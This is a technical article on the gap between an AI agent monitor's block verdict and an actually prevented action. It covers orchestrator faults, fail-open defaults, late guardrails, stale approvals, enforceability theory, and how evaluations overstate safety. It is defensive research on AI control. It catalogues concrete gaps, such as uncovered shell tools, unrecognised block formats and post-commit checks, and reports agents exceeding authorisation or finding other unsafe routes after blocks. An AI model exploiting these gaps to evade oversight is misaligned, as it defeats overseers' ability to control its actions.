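# Whether a monitor's verdict actually stops an AI agent's action

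## The steps between a verdict and a stopped action

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to send an email, run a command or pay a bill. Some of these actions can do harm, so the people who deploy agents often add a monitor, which may be a program, a second model or a person, to judge each action. The monitor's verdict is its decision to allow the action, block it or ask a person. A block verdict is only a message, so other software has to receive it and refuse to carry out the action in time. When that fails, there is an enforcement gap, which is the difference between the actions that count as stopped according to the verdicts and the actions that never happened.

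A check of this kind is possible because the model does not act directly. According to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. That other software is the orchestrator. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls it a harness and describes it as a loop. In each round, the harness queries the model, runs any tool calls that come back, and includes their results in the next query, until the task is finished. Ordinary code handles the steps between the model's request and the action. The enforcement point is the place in that code where a block verdict can still prevent the action.

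### One transfer, from proposal to payment

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant with one tool for sending email and another for transferring money. The assistant must follow three rules: never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, keep transfers to any one recipient under a daily cap, and send nothing more once the user revokes its access. A simple program can check the cap and the revocation because both depend on facts that the system holds. Whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning, so the monitor has to rely on a judge that sometimes errs.

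Suppose the daily cap is 1,000 dollars and the agent has already paid a supplier 800 dollars today. It now proposes to pay another 300. Any monitor given this proposal and the day's total will return a verdict of "block". Whether the money stays in the account depends on six steps: proposal, interception, judgement, delivery of the verdict, the orchestrator's response, and the commit point, after which the tool can't reverse the payment by itself.

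The proposal is structured text with the tool's name, the recipient and the amount. It arrives in fragments as the model writes it, and the connection can drop halfway. One fault Joshi lists is that an orchestrator runs the incomplete call from a reply that broke off. If the monitor reads only finished replies, it never receives this one, and the payment goes out with whatever arguments had arrived. Joshi collected such faults while building one desktop orchestrator, Crewroom, and trying out ten others by hand. On Joshi's own 30-item checklist, Crewroom passes 11 items and fails 14, with 5 untested and no second rater. The catalogue is therefore decent evidence that ordinary software has these faults, but weak evidence of how common they are.

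Next, something has to intercept the proposal. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists three places to do this. A hook inside the orchestrator runs around each tool call and has access to the most information, including which agent made the call, but every framework needs its own adapter. An interposer on the protocol between the orchestrator and the tool server receives each call and result as a structured message, whatever the framework. A proxy on the web traffic to the model's provider is the easiest to move from one system to another, but it has to reconstruct the action from raw messages.

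The usual fault at this step is a tool that the interceptor does not cover. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, the checks on tool calls apply only to functions that the developer has defined. They do not cover the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files, or the tools that OpenAI hosts. A developer might attach the cap to the transfer tool, then months later give the assistant a shell so that it can run the accounting program. If that program can pay suppliers, the assistant now has a second, unchecked route to the same bank account. The application usually cannot intervene when tools run on the provider's side because, as Anthropic notes, a web search or piece of code has usually finished running by the time the application sees it. Coverage is the share of executed actions that the monitor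 was given to judge. At 90 percent coverage, even a monitor that never errs leaves one executed action in ten unjudged.

At the judgement step, the monitor can apply the right rule to an incorrect description of the action. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a case in their own library, where one adapter supplied the data as nested records and another used flat names, such as `output.pii_detected`. A rule written for the flat names worked in the enforcing code but evaluated to false without warning in the measuring code, so the same contract yielded two different compliance rates. If the mismatch had been in the enforcing code of a payments assistant, the cap rule would have looked for the amount under a name that did not exist, found no excess, and allowed the 300-dollar payment. The monitor can also make a mistake when one reply from the model contains several tool calls. If it compares each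 of two 150-dollar transfers with the 800 dollars already spent, both fit under the cap, but together they bring the total to 1,100 dollars, which exceeds it. Ray's formal model avoids this by having the monitor decide each action from the history of effects already committed, which assumes that the orchestrator processes actions one at a time.

The verdict must then get back to the framework, and frameworks differ in how they represent a block. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention four conventions, in which a hook returns "false", declines to call the next function in line, does not wait for the next layer of software, or raises an error. If an adapter returns "false" to a framework that reacts only to errors, the action is not stopped, even though the monitor's own log shows a block. A person's answer can also be applied to the wrong request. Joshi describes orchestrators that keep a single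 slot for "the current request", so if a transfer request arrives just after an email request, the user's approval of the email can be applied to a transfer they never saw. Giving each request its own identifier, and refusing answers with an unknown or used one, prevents this.

The orchestrator must still act on the monitor's verdict, and it may have to reconcile that verdict with the user's own prohibitions, project settings, and small scripts that run before each call. Joshi's rule is that refusals come first and no later layer may turn one into permission. One of the listed ways to break this rule is to let a script's "allow" override a prohibition. In the case of the transfer, the monitor blocked it, but the orchestrator last consulted a convenience script that approved all transfers to known suppliers. Joshi reports that Crewroom itself does not yet decide all refusals first.

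The last step is the commit point. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, places it at the moment when the action becomes visible outside the system, e.g. when the email is handed off for delivery or the request that captures the payment goes out. After that, getting the money back takes the cooperation of the bank or the supplier. A block that arrives while the payment tool is already running must therefore stop the tool itself, and many orchestrators can only stop waiting for it. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults among groups of agents, quotes the specification of MCP, a widely used tool protocol, under which the receiver of a cancel message "is not obligated to actually stop the work", and gives similar limits for other frameworks. Khan measured how stop functions behave in six frameworks and found failures in all of them, which a later section covers.

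A more accurate monitor would not fix these faults, except perhaps some at the judgement step. The faults also recur in the same cases rather than at random. The interceptor misses every call to a tool it does not cover, and a block always fails if the framework does not recognise its form. If each of the six steps instead worked 99 times in 100, independently of the others, about 94 percent of block verdicts would take effect. Because the faults are not random, an average over many transfers can look good even when one kind of transfer has no protection.

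### No verdict, and a verdict too late

A monitor may also return no verdict because it crashes, the network fails, or the rules file does not load. Bhardwaj and colleagues define two policies for errors in the enforcement path: a fail-closed system denies the action, and a fail-open system permits it. The same terms apply whenever no usable verdict arrives, including after a timeout. Under fail-open, the 300-dollar transfer goes through without any approval. Under fail-closed, it waits until the monitor recovers, as does every legitimate payment. People disagree about which default is better, a question that belongs in the discussion of how deployed systems behave.

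The policy determines what happens to the action, but not how to count it afterwards. Bhardwaj and colleagues add a third state, the unevaluated action, on which the monitor reached no verdict and which counts as neither compliant nor violating. Suppose the monitor finds 80 out of 100 transfers compliant and 10 in violation, and crashes on the remaining 10. Leaving out the crashes gives a compliance rate of 80 in 90, or 89 percent. Counting them as compliant gives 90 percent and counting them as violations gives 80 percent, but neither figure shows that the monitor failed on a tenth of the transfers. Software can also fail to record the difference between an unevaluated action and a compliant one. In an OpenAI library for adding checks to model calls, a check that fails to run by default returns "false" for "this check was triggered", the same value as a check that ran and found nothing wrong.

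A block can also come after the action has run. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a denial pre-action if it prevents the action from executing, and post-action if it lets the action execute but withholds the result. They regard post-action denial as a form of redaction, and hold that only pre-action denial enforces a rule on an irreversible operation. In OpenAI's toolkit, a guardrail on a tool can return the same instruction, to reject the content, in both cases. If the guardrail runs before the tool, the orchestrator skips the call. If it runs after the tool, the orchestrator replaces the output with a rejection message. This replacement is useful when the tool reads a confidential file, because the agent never receives the text and cannot pass it on. For the transfer it is worse than useless, because the supplier already has the money and the agent, seeing a rejection, may well try again. Some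 interception points offer only post-action denial, so Bhardwaj and colleagues publish a table of where their library cannot enforce anything. They argue that users would misread a bare "enforcement enabled".

A check can also run at the same time as the action. By default, OpenAI's guardrails on user input start alongside the model and its tool calls to save time, and the documentation warns that the model may already have run tools when such a guardrail triggers. Suppose the verdict takes *v* seconds to reach the orchestrator, and a payment takes *c* seconds from its start to its commit point. If both start together, a block can prevent the payment only when *v* is smaller than *c*. If a language model needs two seconds to judge and a bank interface needs half a second to pay, the payment commits before the block arrives. If the payment must instead wait for the verdict, a block can prevent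 it however slow the monitor is, but an approved payment commits after *v* + *c* seconds at the earliest. OpenAI advises developers to use the blocking mode when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and the parallel mode when speed matters more.

A check that comes too late to stop a first transfer can still prevent a second, freeze the account, or alert someone at the bank while a recall is possible, but it can't prevent the action the monitor was judging. A check meant to prevent an action has to finish before the action commits, but the agent can do other work in the meantime. *Kairos* (2026), a design for enforcing security rules on agents, holds outgoing effects in a staging area and validates them when they are about to commit. The agent can go on to its next task while the payment sits in the queue. *Kairos* argues that this adds less overhead than blocking at the proposal,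 as long as violations are rare. The software must tell the agent when it refuses a held effect, since the agent would otherwise continue as if the supplier had been paid.

### The reference monitor and two design principles

Computer security faced the same problem half a century ago, with users instead of agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The danger was a legitimate user who writes hostile programs. The panel's answer was the reference monitor, the notion that the system checks all references by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations,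 such as reading or writing, in each cell. Anderson called the hardware and software that implement the idea the reference validation mechanism.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because its checks can't be trusted if a user can alter it. The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements themselves. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

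The HIS 635, a mainframe of the time running the GCOS III operating system, shows how a working check can fail the requirement of constant use. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, which did this for it, mostly with the memory check off. Anderson argued that the operating system itself did not qualify as the reference validation mechanism, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

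Anderson's reference monitor stands in the path of every reference and either allows or blocks it, so deciding and enforcing are one act. The monitors that people now attach to agents often only decide, and leave enforcement to an orchestrator that someone else wrote. This division of labour creates the enforcement gap. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for agents that write software, returns to the older arrangement. It holds each system call, a program's request to the operating system, until a stored profile or a language model has decided whether to allow it. Its paper contrasts this with approaches that observe events and react after they occur.

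It is fairly clear that the mechanism should sit outside the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, argues that a reference monitor cannot be placed in the prompt, the text that the model receives as instructions. A rule written there reaches the model in the same input as untrusted data, and the data can override it. The paper adds that placing the monitor outside the model is necessary but not sufficient, because the check must also cover every path.

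Anderson's demand for smallness is harder to meet. A counter that adds up a day's transfers is small enough to test exhaustively, but a language model that judges whether an email contains personal data is not. The part that refuses actions can still be kept small. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes a boundary at which the tool runs an action only if it receives a signed permission for exactly that action, whoever or whatever issued the judgement. In Fatmi's own benchmark on a single workstation, all 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop ended in denial or postponement. This is a small test by the system's designer, but it tests the right component, because the permission check can stay simple even if the judge is large and fallible.

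Fatmi's design also follows fail-safe defaults, one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited it to E. Glaser, who had chaired Anderson's panel. Under this principle, the system denies access unless it finds a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer leaves a legitimate supplier off a list of permitted recipients, the assistant cannot pay that supplier, and somebody complains the same day. With a list of forbidden recipients, a missing entry lets the payment through, and normal use gives no sign of the mistake. The argument depends on somebody noticing the refusal. When an agent works overnight with nobody watching, a wrongful refusal may surface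 only as an unfinished task, though the money stays in place.

If a monitor returns no verdict, the principle favours failing closed, because a missing verdict is not a permission. The use of "fail-safe" has since drifted. In OpenAI's library, the system continues by default when a check fails to run. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode" and the stricter alternative "Fail-Secure Mode". The stricter mode is the fail-safe one in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, so a developer who picks a setting by its name can get the opposite of what the textbooks mean.

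Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation generalises Anderson's demand that the mechanism always be invoked: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means that every action with an outside effect must pass through the enforcement point. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly extended the principle to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. These are the times when an orchestrator replays a crashed task or finishes off a queue, and when developers are least likely to think of the monitor. *Kairos* uses the principle to argue for placing the check at the outermost edge of the computer, where data enters and leaves, because a check on tool calls covers only the actions that the agent declares.

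They also warned against saving time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the system has to update every stored result if the authority changes. Orchestrators for agents store many such results, since asking a person or a second model about each step is slow. *AgentBouncer* stores each decision of its language model for the rest of the agent's run, and can extend a permission for one resource to everything else in the same folder and its subfolders. Joshi lists the case of an old "always allow" that overrides a newer prohibition. Ray's assistant must send nothing further after the user revokes access. If the user approved payments to the supplier at nine o'clock and revoked the assistant's access at ten, an orchestrator that relies on stored results at eleven will find the approval and pay.

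## Theory: which rules can be enforced by blocking actions

Even if the monitor receives every action, its verdict arrives before the commit point, and the orchestrator obeys it, the monitor cannot enforce some rules, because no single action breaks them and it has nothing to block. Since 2000, researchers have worked out which rules program monitors can enforce, and Ray has revised the answer for agents whose actions are irreversible.

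### Violations that are complete at some step

One can write a run of a program as a sequence of actions, and a rule as the set of runs it allows. A rule is a safety property if every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Under a daily cap of 1,000 dollars, "pay 800, pay 300" is such a beginning, since nothing the agent does afterwards undoes the excess. In symbols, a set *P* of allowed infinite runs is a safety property if

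for every *x* ∉ *P* there is an *n* such that *x*₁…*x*ₙ*y* ∉ *P* for every continuation *y*.

The violation is complete at the first such step *n*, so a monitor that blocks this step prevents the violation. A rule that the agent must eventually file a report has no such step, because the agent could always still file it later. Rules that any finite run can still satisfy by continuing are called liveness properties.

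*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next one would break a rule. Such a monitor cannot use information about future steps, and the program may stop at any point, so every partial run it allows must itself satisfy the rule. If the monitor rejects a run, it must also do so after finitely many steps. Rules that meet both conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and halts the program before it can send a message in the second.

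### Holding actions back

Real monitors often do something milder than halting the whole program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) described monitors that can also suppress single actions, insert actions of their own, or do both. They called monitors that do both edit automata. They required any monitor to be sound, meaning that what outsiders observe always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obey it.

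In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that edit automata can enforce more than safety properties. These monitors withhold actions while making it appear to the program that the actions have happened, and release them once together they form an allowed run. This works for any reasonable rule under which an infinite run is allowed exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. Such rules include all safety properties and some others, such as a rule that any run that does anything must eventually include an audit. The monitor enforces that rule by withholding every action until the audit appears.

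A monitor can't always pretend that an action has happened while holding it back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't feign sending an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Memory is another limit. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) mentions earlier research showing that some rules are enforceable in theory but would take an infeasible amount of memory. The first limit matters more for agents, because most tool calls return something that the model reads before choosing its next step. Holding actions back therefore works best when the agent can do without the result for a while, as with the queued payment in *Kairos*.

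Holding back an action's effects can also help a monitor find out what the action does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run shell commands, where a short command may start a script with many effects. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, holds its network requests, checks the effects it observes, and then commits or discards them. It holds the effects only until it reaches a verdict, whereas an edit automaton may have to wait for something the agent does later.

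### Ray's theorem about gates

Ray asks which rules a monitor can still enforce when it must decide at once and can't take anything back. Ray defines a gate as a computable function of the effects committed so far, the proposed action, and the output of any judges. Before the proposed action commits, the gate returns "allow", "block" or a substitute action. Ray models a block as a no-op, an action with no external effect.

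A gate is sound if the committed actions obey the rule whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it passes on every action of a compliant agent unchanged and without delay. A gate that blocks everything is sound for the transfer cap but not transparent, and one that allows everything has the opposite problem. A gate enforces a rule effectively if it is both sound and transparent.

Theorem 1 concerns gates built as register automata. These are simple machines with finitely many states, a fixed number of memory cells, and counters that they can keep separately for each recipient or other key. *T* stands for the tests that the machine may apply to the data, and Π for a fixed list of yes-or-no facts that an infallible source, an oracle, supplies. Good(*P*) is the set of finite beginnings that do not yet contain a complete violation, and RA[*T*; Π] is the class of rules whose good beginnings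 such a machine can recognise. For any rule *P* that allows at least one run, the theorem reads:

a deterministic (*T*; Π)-gate can effectively enforce *P* ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) is recognisable in RA[*T*; Π].

A gate can enforce a rule if and only if every violation is complete at some step and the gate can detect that step when the agent proposes it.

One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recognising machine alongside the agent and refuses any action that would put the machine in a bad state. No violation can take effect, and the gate never refuses a compliant agent's actions.

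The other half of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite run *x* whose every finite beginning an agent could still extend into an allowed run. Let an agent propose the actions of *x* one by one. At each action, the gate has the same information as it would have about a compliant agent that began the same way, so transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows all of *x*, so it is not sound. Ray shows that the gate cannot avoid this by making random decisions or substituting other actions.

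Ray's formal definition of soundness has a small gap. It requires only that every finite beginning of the committed run can still be extended to a run that obeys the rule. For some rules that are not safety properties, every beginning can be extended this way, so a gate that allows everything would count as sound. The proof works once soundness requires the complete run to obey the rule, as it does in Ligatti and colleagues' definition.

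### A payment that must be followed by a confirmation

Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Two agents each propose a payment as their first action. The first will then confirm it, while the second will answer emails forever and never confirm it. When the gate has to decide, the history is empty and the proposal is identical in both cases. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with the first agent, which complies with the rule, so the gate is not transparent. If it allows the payment, the second agent breaks the rule with an irreversible payment, so the gate is not sound. A more accurate judge would not help, because it would receive the same input in both cases.

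An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation and then releasing both. Ray concludes that gates are strictly weaker than edit automata, and attributes the difference to irreversibility. In practice, holding the payment works if the agent confirms by entering an invoice number in the accounts, but not if the confirmation is the supplier's receipt, which will never arrive while the monitor is holding the money. Ligatti and colleagues show that their method cannot enforce a rule requiring every opened resource to be closed again when there are two or more resources, because a valid run may have some resource open at every moment. The same limit applies to overlapping payments that each need their own confirmation, at least if the monitor has to preserve the order of actions.

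An obvious repair is to add a deadline, so that every payment must have its confirmation within three days. This is a safety property, because the violation is complete when the third day ends, but a gate still can't enforce it. Schneider had already noticed that a monitor can stop a program but not the clock, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned this observation into a general condition in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). They distinguish actions the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if every violation is completed by an action the monitor can prevent. A ban on logging in for three time units after a failure meets this condition because the monitor can refuse the login, but a requirement to deliver within three time units of a request does not, because a clock tick completes the violation.

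A developer can rewrite the rule so that violating it requires an action the gate controls. For example, the gate could refuse a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first. Schneider's paper has a rule of this kind, under which a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except provide the service. Schneider notes that the seller can still stop altogether and keep the money.

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents that follow office procedures, such as booking a business trip. Their monitor blocks the agent's final "done" call while a required step is incomplete. They found that blocking alone can leave an agent repeating the same forbidden call, so their system also names a permitted step that would advance the task. This makes completion more likely, but the payment still goes unconfirmed if the agent crashes before it calls "done".

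### Three rules for the payments assistant

Ray's assistant, introduced earlier, has three rules to follow. The transfer cap is the easiest to enforce. The gate keeps one counter for each pair of recipient *k* and day *w*, and allows a transfer of *v* dollars only if

*spent*(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*,

where *c* is the cap. A new day is simply a new key, so nothing needs resetting. The day has to come from a clock that the gate can trust, because the machine has no means of checking a date that somebody else supplies. The counter also has to follow the payments that really committed. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the last transfer went through, the software must decide whether to count it, and the theorem has no answer because it takes the history of effects as known.

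Enforcing the rule against sending anything after the user revokes access takes a single flag. Revoking access sets the flag, and the gate checks it before every send. The gate can't prevent or hasten the revocation, but it doesn't need to, because only a later send breaks the rule, and the gate can block that send. The theorem assumes that events happen in a definite order. In real software, the user may revoke access while an email is being sent, and the rule then holds only if the flag is set before the gate last checks it.

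The last rule, against emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list, is also a safety property, and the violation is complete when the email is sent. A lookup settles whether the recipient is approved, but the content of the email needs a judge. "The tenant in flat 4 is back in hospital" contains no name or number, yet it identifies somebody to anyone who knows the building. Theorem 1 covers this rule only if Π includes a fact about each email that is always correct. In practice, a language model acts as the judge and gives the email a risk score, and the gate blocks the email if the score is above some threshold. The gate therefore enforces a different rule without fail, which is never to send outsiders a text that the judge scores above the threshold. If the judge scores a sensitive email too low, the email goes out even though the gate has worked as designed. How often that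 happens is a statistical question, which Ray treats separately.

A developer can avoid needing the judge by enforcing a stricter rule. Blocking every email to an unapproved recipient requires only the lookup, and it guarantees that no personal data reaches those recipients by email. Schneider notes that, in general, enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one but forbids some acceptable runs. In this case, the assistant could no longer email the office's opening hours to an unapproved recipient.

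Tether is a compromise for files. Its user marks sensitive files beforehand, and the monitor passes the mark on whenever data may have moved. If a script reads a marked file and then writes another, the second file gets the mark even if the script copied nothing. Before an upload, the monitor again only has to look up whether the file is marked. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two sets of coding tasks, counting only runs whose actions it could trace completely. It blocked every attack, and wrongly blocked 2.3 percent of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0 percent in the other. These error rates are modest, but Tether does not protect a sensitive file that nobody marked.

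### What the theorems take for granted

Ray's gate is a function, so it always returns a decision, and the committed run is defined as what the gate lets through. The model doesn't represent crashed monitors, timeouts, fail-open defaults or blocks that the framework doesn't recognise, so the enforcement gap is zero by assumption. A proof that a rule is enforceable gives a developer reason to try enforcing it, but doesn't show whether their orchestrator succeeds.

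The theorems also assume complete mediation, meaning that the monitor checks every action the rule covers. Schneider warned that this takes work even for the simple ban on sending after reading, because a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that a rule for simulated military planning agents, however well written, works only if every tool that can produce the forbidden effect goes through the check.

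Theorem 1 also simplifies by treating a block as a no-op. Ray acknowledges that it ignores a block's delay, its visibility to the agent, and any retries that follow. If the assistant cancels a hotel booking to make a cheaper one and the cap then blocks the new payment, the user has no room even though the cap has held. Agents also respond to refusals. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions in simulated customer transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls for replication of this result, which comes from a single study. A sound gate would have blocked the other routes as well, but Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the agents would then have completed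 more tasks.

Tether shows how much can currently be proved about a working system. Sistla and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify, among other things, that adding a permission to Tether's rules can never override an existing refusal. The proofs are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", so they apply to a real computer only if Tether correctly translates the operating system's calls into these actions. The designers have no proof that the translation is correct, so they test it. They generate chains of file operations, carry out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and compare Tether's verdict with the one the known chain should produce.

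## Evaluations that count a flagged action as a stopped one

The theorems assume that a block takes effect, and so do most evaluations of monitors. Researchers usually score a monitor on recorded actions already labelled as violations or as harmless. The miss rate is the share of violations that the monitor allows, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. In *EMBGuard* (2026), for example, a monitor for robots and other embodied agents receives a proposed action and a camera image for each step of a recorded run, and each step is scored separately. No action runs during such a test, so the scores measure only the monitor's verdicts.

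### From a detection score to a safety claim

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports scores of this kind for auto mode, a setting of the widely used coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and a miss rate of 17 percent on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent from sampling error alone. The set also omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because each of the 52 was either refused by an employee or discovered afterwards. Many actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code allows reading, searching and editing files inside the project without consulting it.

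Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses detection scores to support its claim that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and once in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of them. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so nothing dangerous could run whatever a tester answered. That protected the testers, but it means the experiment compares the testers' verdicts with the classifier's.

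The comparison is fairly convincing, because a user's refusal and a classifier's block both pass through the same product and so probably take effect about equally often. Auto mode may even check more commands than users do, since nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. But the experiment doesn't show that auto mode prevents 89 percent of dangerous commands, because it never tested whether the blocked commands were actually stopped.

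Anthropic has other evidence that comes closer to measuring outcomes. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. These figures count actions that took place, so they include any failures of enforcement. They are weaker in other ways, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures don't measure how common such harm is in unflagged sessions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

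Evaluations in AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model acts against its overseers, also commonly treat a caught action as prevented.

### The missing terms

A monitor stops a violating action only if four things happen in turn. The monitor must receive the action, reach a verdict on it, and return a block, and the block must then prevent the action. Call the chances of these *c* for coverage, *a* for availability, *r* for the detection rate and *e* for the enforcement rate. Each is a rate among the violations that passed the step before, so *r*, for instance, is the share of blocks among violations that got any verdict. By the chain rule of probability, the monitor stops a share *c·a·r·e* of all violations. In a fail-open system the others take effect:

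share taking effect = 1 − *c·a·r·e*.

The values *c* = 0.98, *a* = 0.995, *r* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.97 are illustrative, not measurements from a real system. With these values, out of 10,000 violating actions, 9,800 reach the monitor, 9,751 get a verdict, 9,263 get a verdict to block, and the software stops 8,986. The other 1,014, or 10.1 percent, take effect. A reader who knew only the detection rate would expect 5 percent. Even with perfect detection, 5.4 percent would take effect.

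*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) uses a version with two factors, the chance that a check flags a bad step and the chance that the controlling software then halts. The benefit of better detection is proportional to the second factor. With all four terms, raising *r* by one percentage point removes *c·a·e* points of harm, which is 0.95 with the values above but only 0.49 if half of all blocks hold. If no block holds, a monitor that flags 90 percent of violations prevents none of them.

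In a fail-closed system, a missing verdict counts as a block, which the orchestrator still has to carry out. Of the violations that reach the monitor, a share *a·r* gets a real block and a share 1 − *a* gets a default one, so

share taking effect = 1 − *c·e*·(*a·r* + 1 − *a*).

This assumes that default blocks work as often as blocks based on a verdict. The result is 9.7 percent, only slightly better than 10.1 percent, because only 49 of the 10,000 violations reached the monitor but got no verdict. Failing closed also doesn't stop the 200 that never reached the monitor.

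The formulas hold even if the four kinds of failure are not independent, but the rates must be measured on violations, because an average over all actions can be badly wrong. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for coverage. It studies AttriGuard, a guardrail that first tests whether the agent would still propose a call if outside text had less influence on it. Calls that survive this test pass automatically, and the others go to a stricter review. In 24 constructed cases, each run repeatedly, 57.5 percent of the unauthorised calls passed automatically, compared with 29.2 percent of the authorised ones. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36.3 percent of the unauthorised calls and 47.1 percent of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If all the blocks came from the review, it blocked about 85 percent of the unauthorised calls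 it received, so an evaluation of the review alone would have rated it a good detector.

Availability can fail in the same selective way. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages, and only actions flagged by the first stage go on to the second. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) replayed the requests that Claude Code had sent to this classifier on a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all 197 second-stage requests. Claude Code did not use Opus 5.5 for the check, so the result doesn't measure how often its own classifier fails. It does show that missing verdicts can fall entirely on the actions that look most suspicious.

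Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 actions, 100 of which are violations, and returns no verdict on 50 of the 10,000. Its availability is 99.5 percent. If the 50 are random, they will include 0.5 violations on average. But if they include 20 violations, availability for violations is only 80 percent. The table shows how this changes the share of violations that take effect, with the other inputs unchanged.

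| Illustrative case | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs as above | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| Perfect detection (*r* = 1) | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Outages coincide with violations (*a* = 0.80) | 27.8% | 8.7% |

The choice between failing open and failing closed makes little difference in the first row but a difference of 19 percentage points in the last. The fail-closed figure improves with more outages because a default block stops violations that the monitor would have missed. The default block also stops harmless actions.

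Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents working one after the other failed on the same tasks. One agent failed 39.4 percent of the tasks and the other 37.2 percent. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent, but when the two ran the same model, they failed together on 36.3 percent. Part of this overlap may come from the first agent handing bad work to the second, although failures were also correlated when the agents worked separately. They did not study monitors, but their result is a good reason not to multiply average rates for a monitor and an agent built on the same model.

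### Missing verdicts in the statistics

Unevaluated actions also distort the compliance rate, the share of actions that obey the rules. Let *p* be the compliance rate among evaluated actions and *u* the share of actions without a verdict. If the software counts unevaluated actions as compliant, the reported rate is

*p*(1 − *u*) + *u* = *p* + *u*(1 − *p*).

The reported rate therefore rises as the monitor fails more often. If *p* is 90 percent, the compliance rate is 99 percent when the monitor is down for nine actions in ten and 100 percent when it never runs.

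Leaving unevaluated actions out of the denominator, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do, removes this inflation, but the result is unbiased only if the missing actions resemble the others. In the example with 50 outages, suppose the monitor judges correctly whenever it reaches a verdict. It then finds 80 violations among 9,950 evaluated actions, a compliance rate of 99.2 percent. The true rate is close, at 99.0 percent, but the record omits a fifth of the violations. A safer report would state the number of unevaluated actions and the range of possible violations, which here runs from 80, if all 50 missing actions were compliant, to 130, if none were.

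In a fail-closed system, missing verdicts can instead look like good detection. When Opus 5.5 refused all the second-stage requests, Claude Code blocked the actions by rule, and misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But blocks on authorised actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224, so the misses alone would wrongly suggest that the stronger model was far better at recognising violations.

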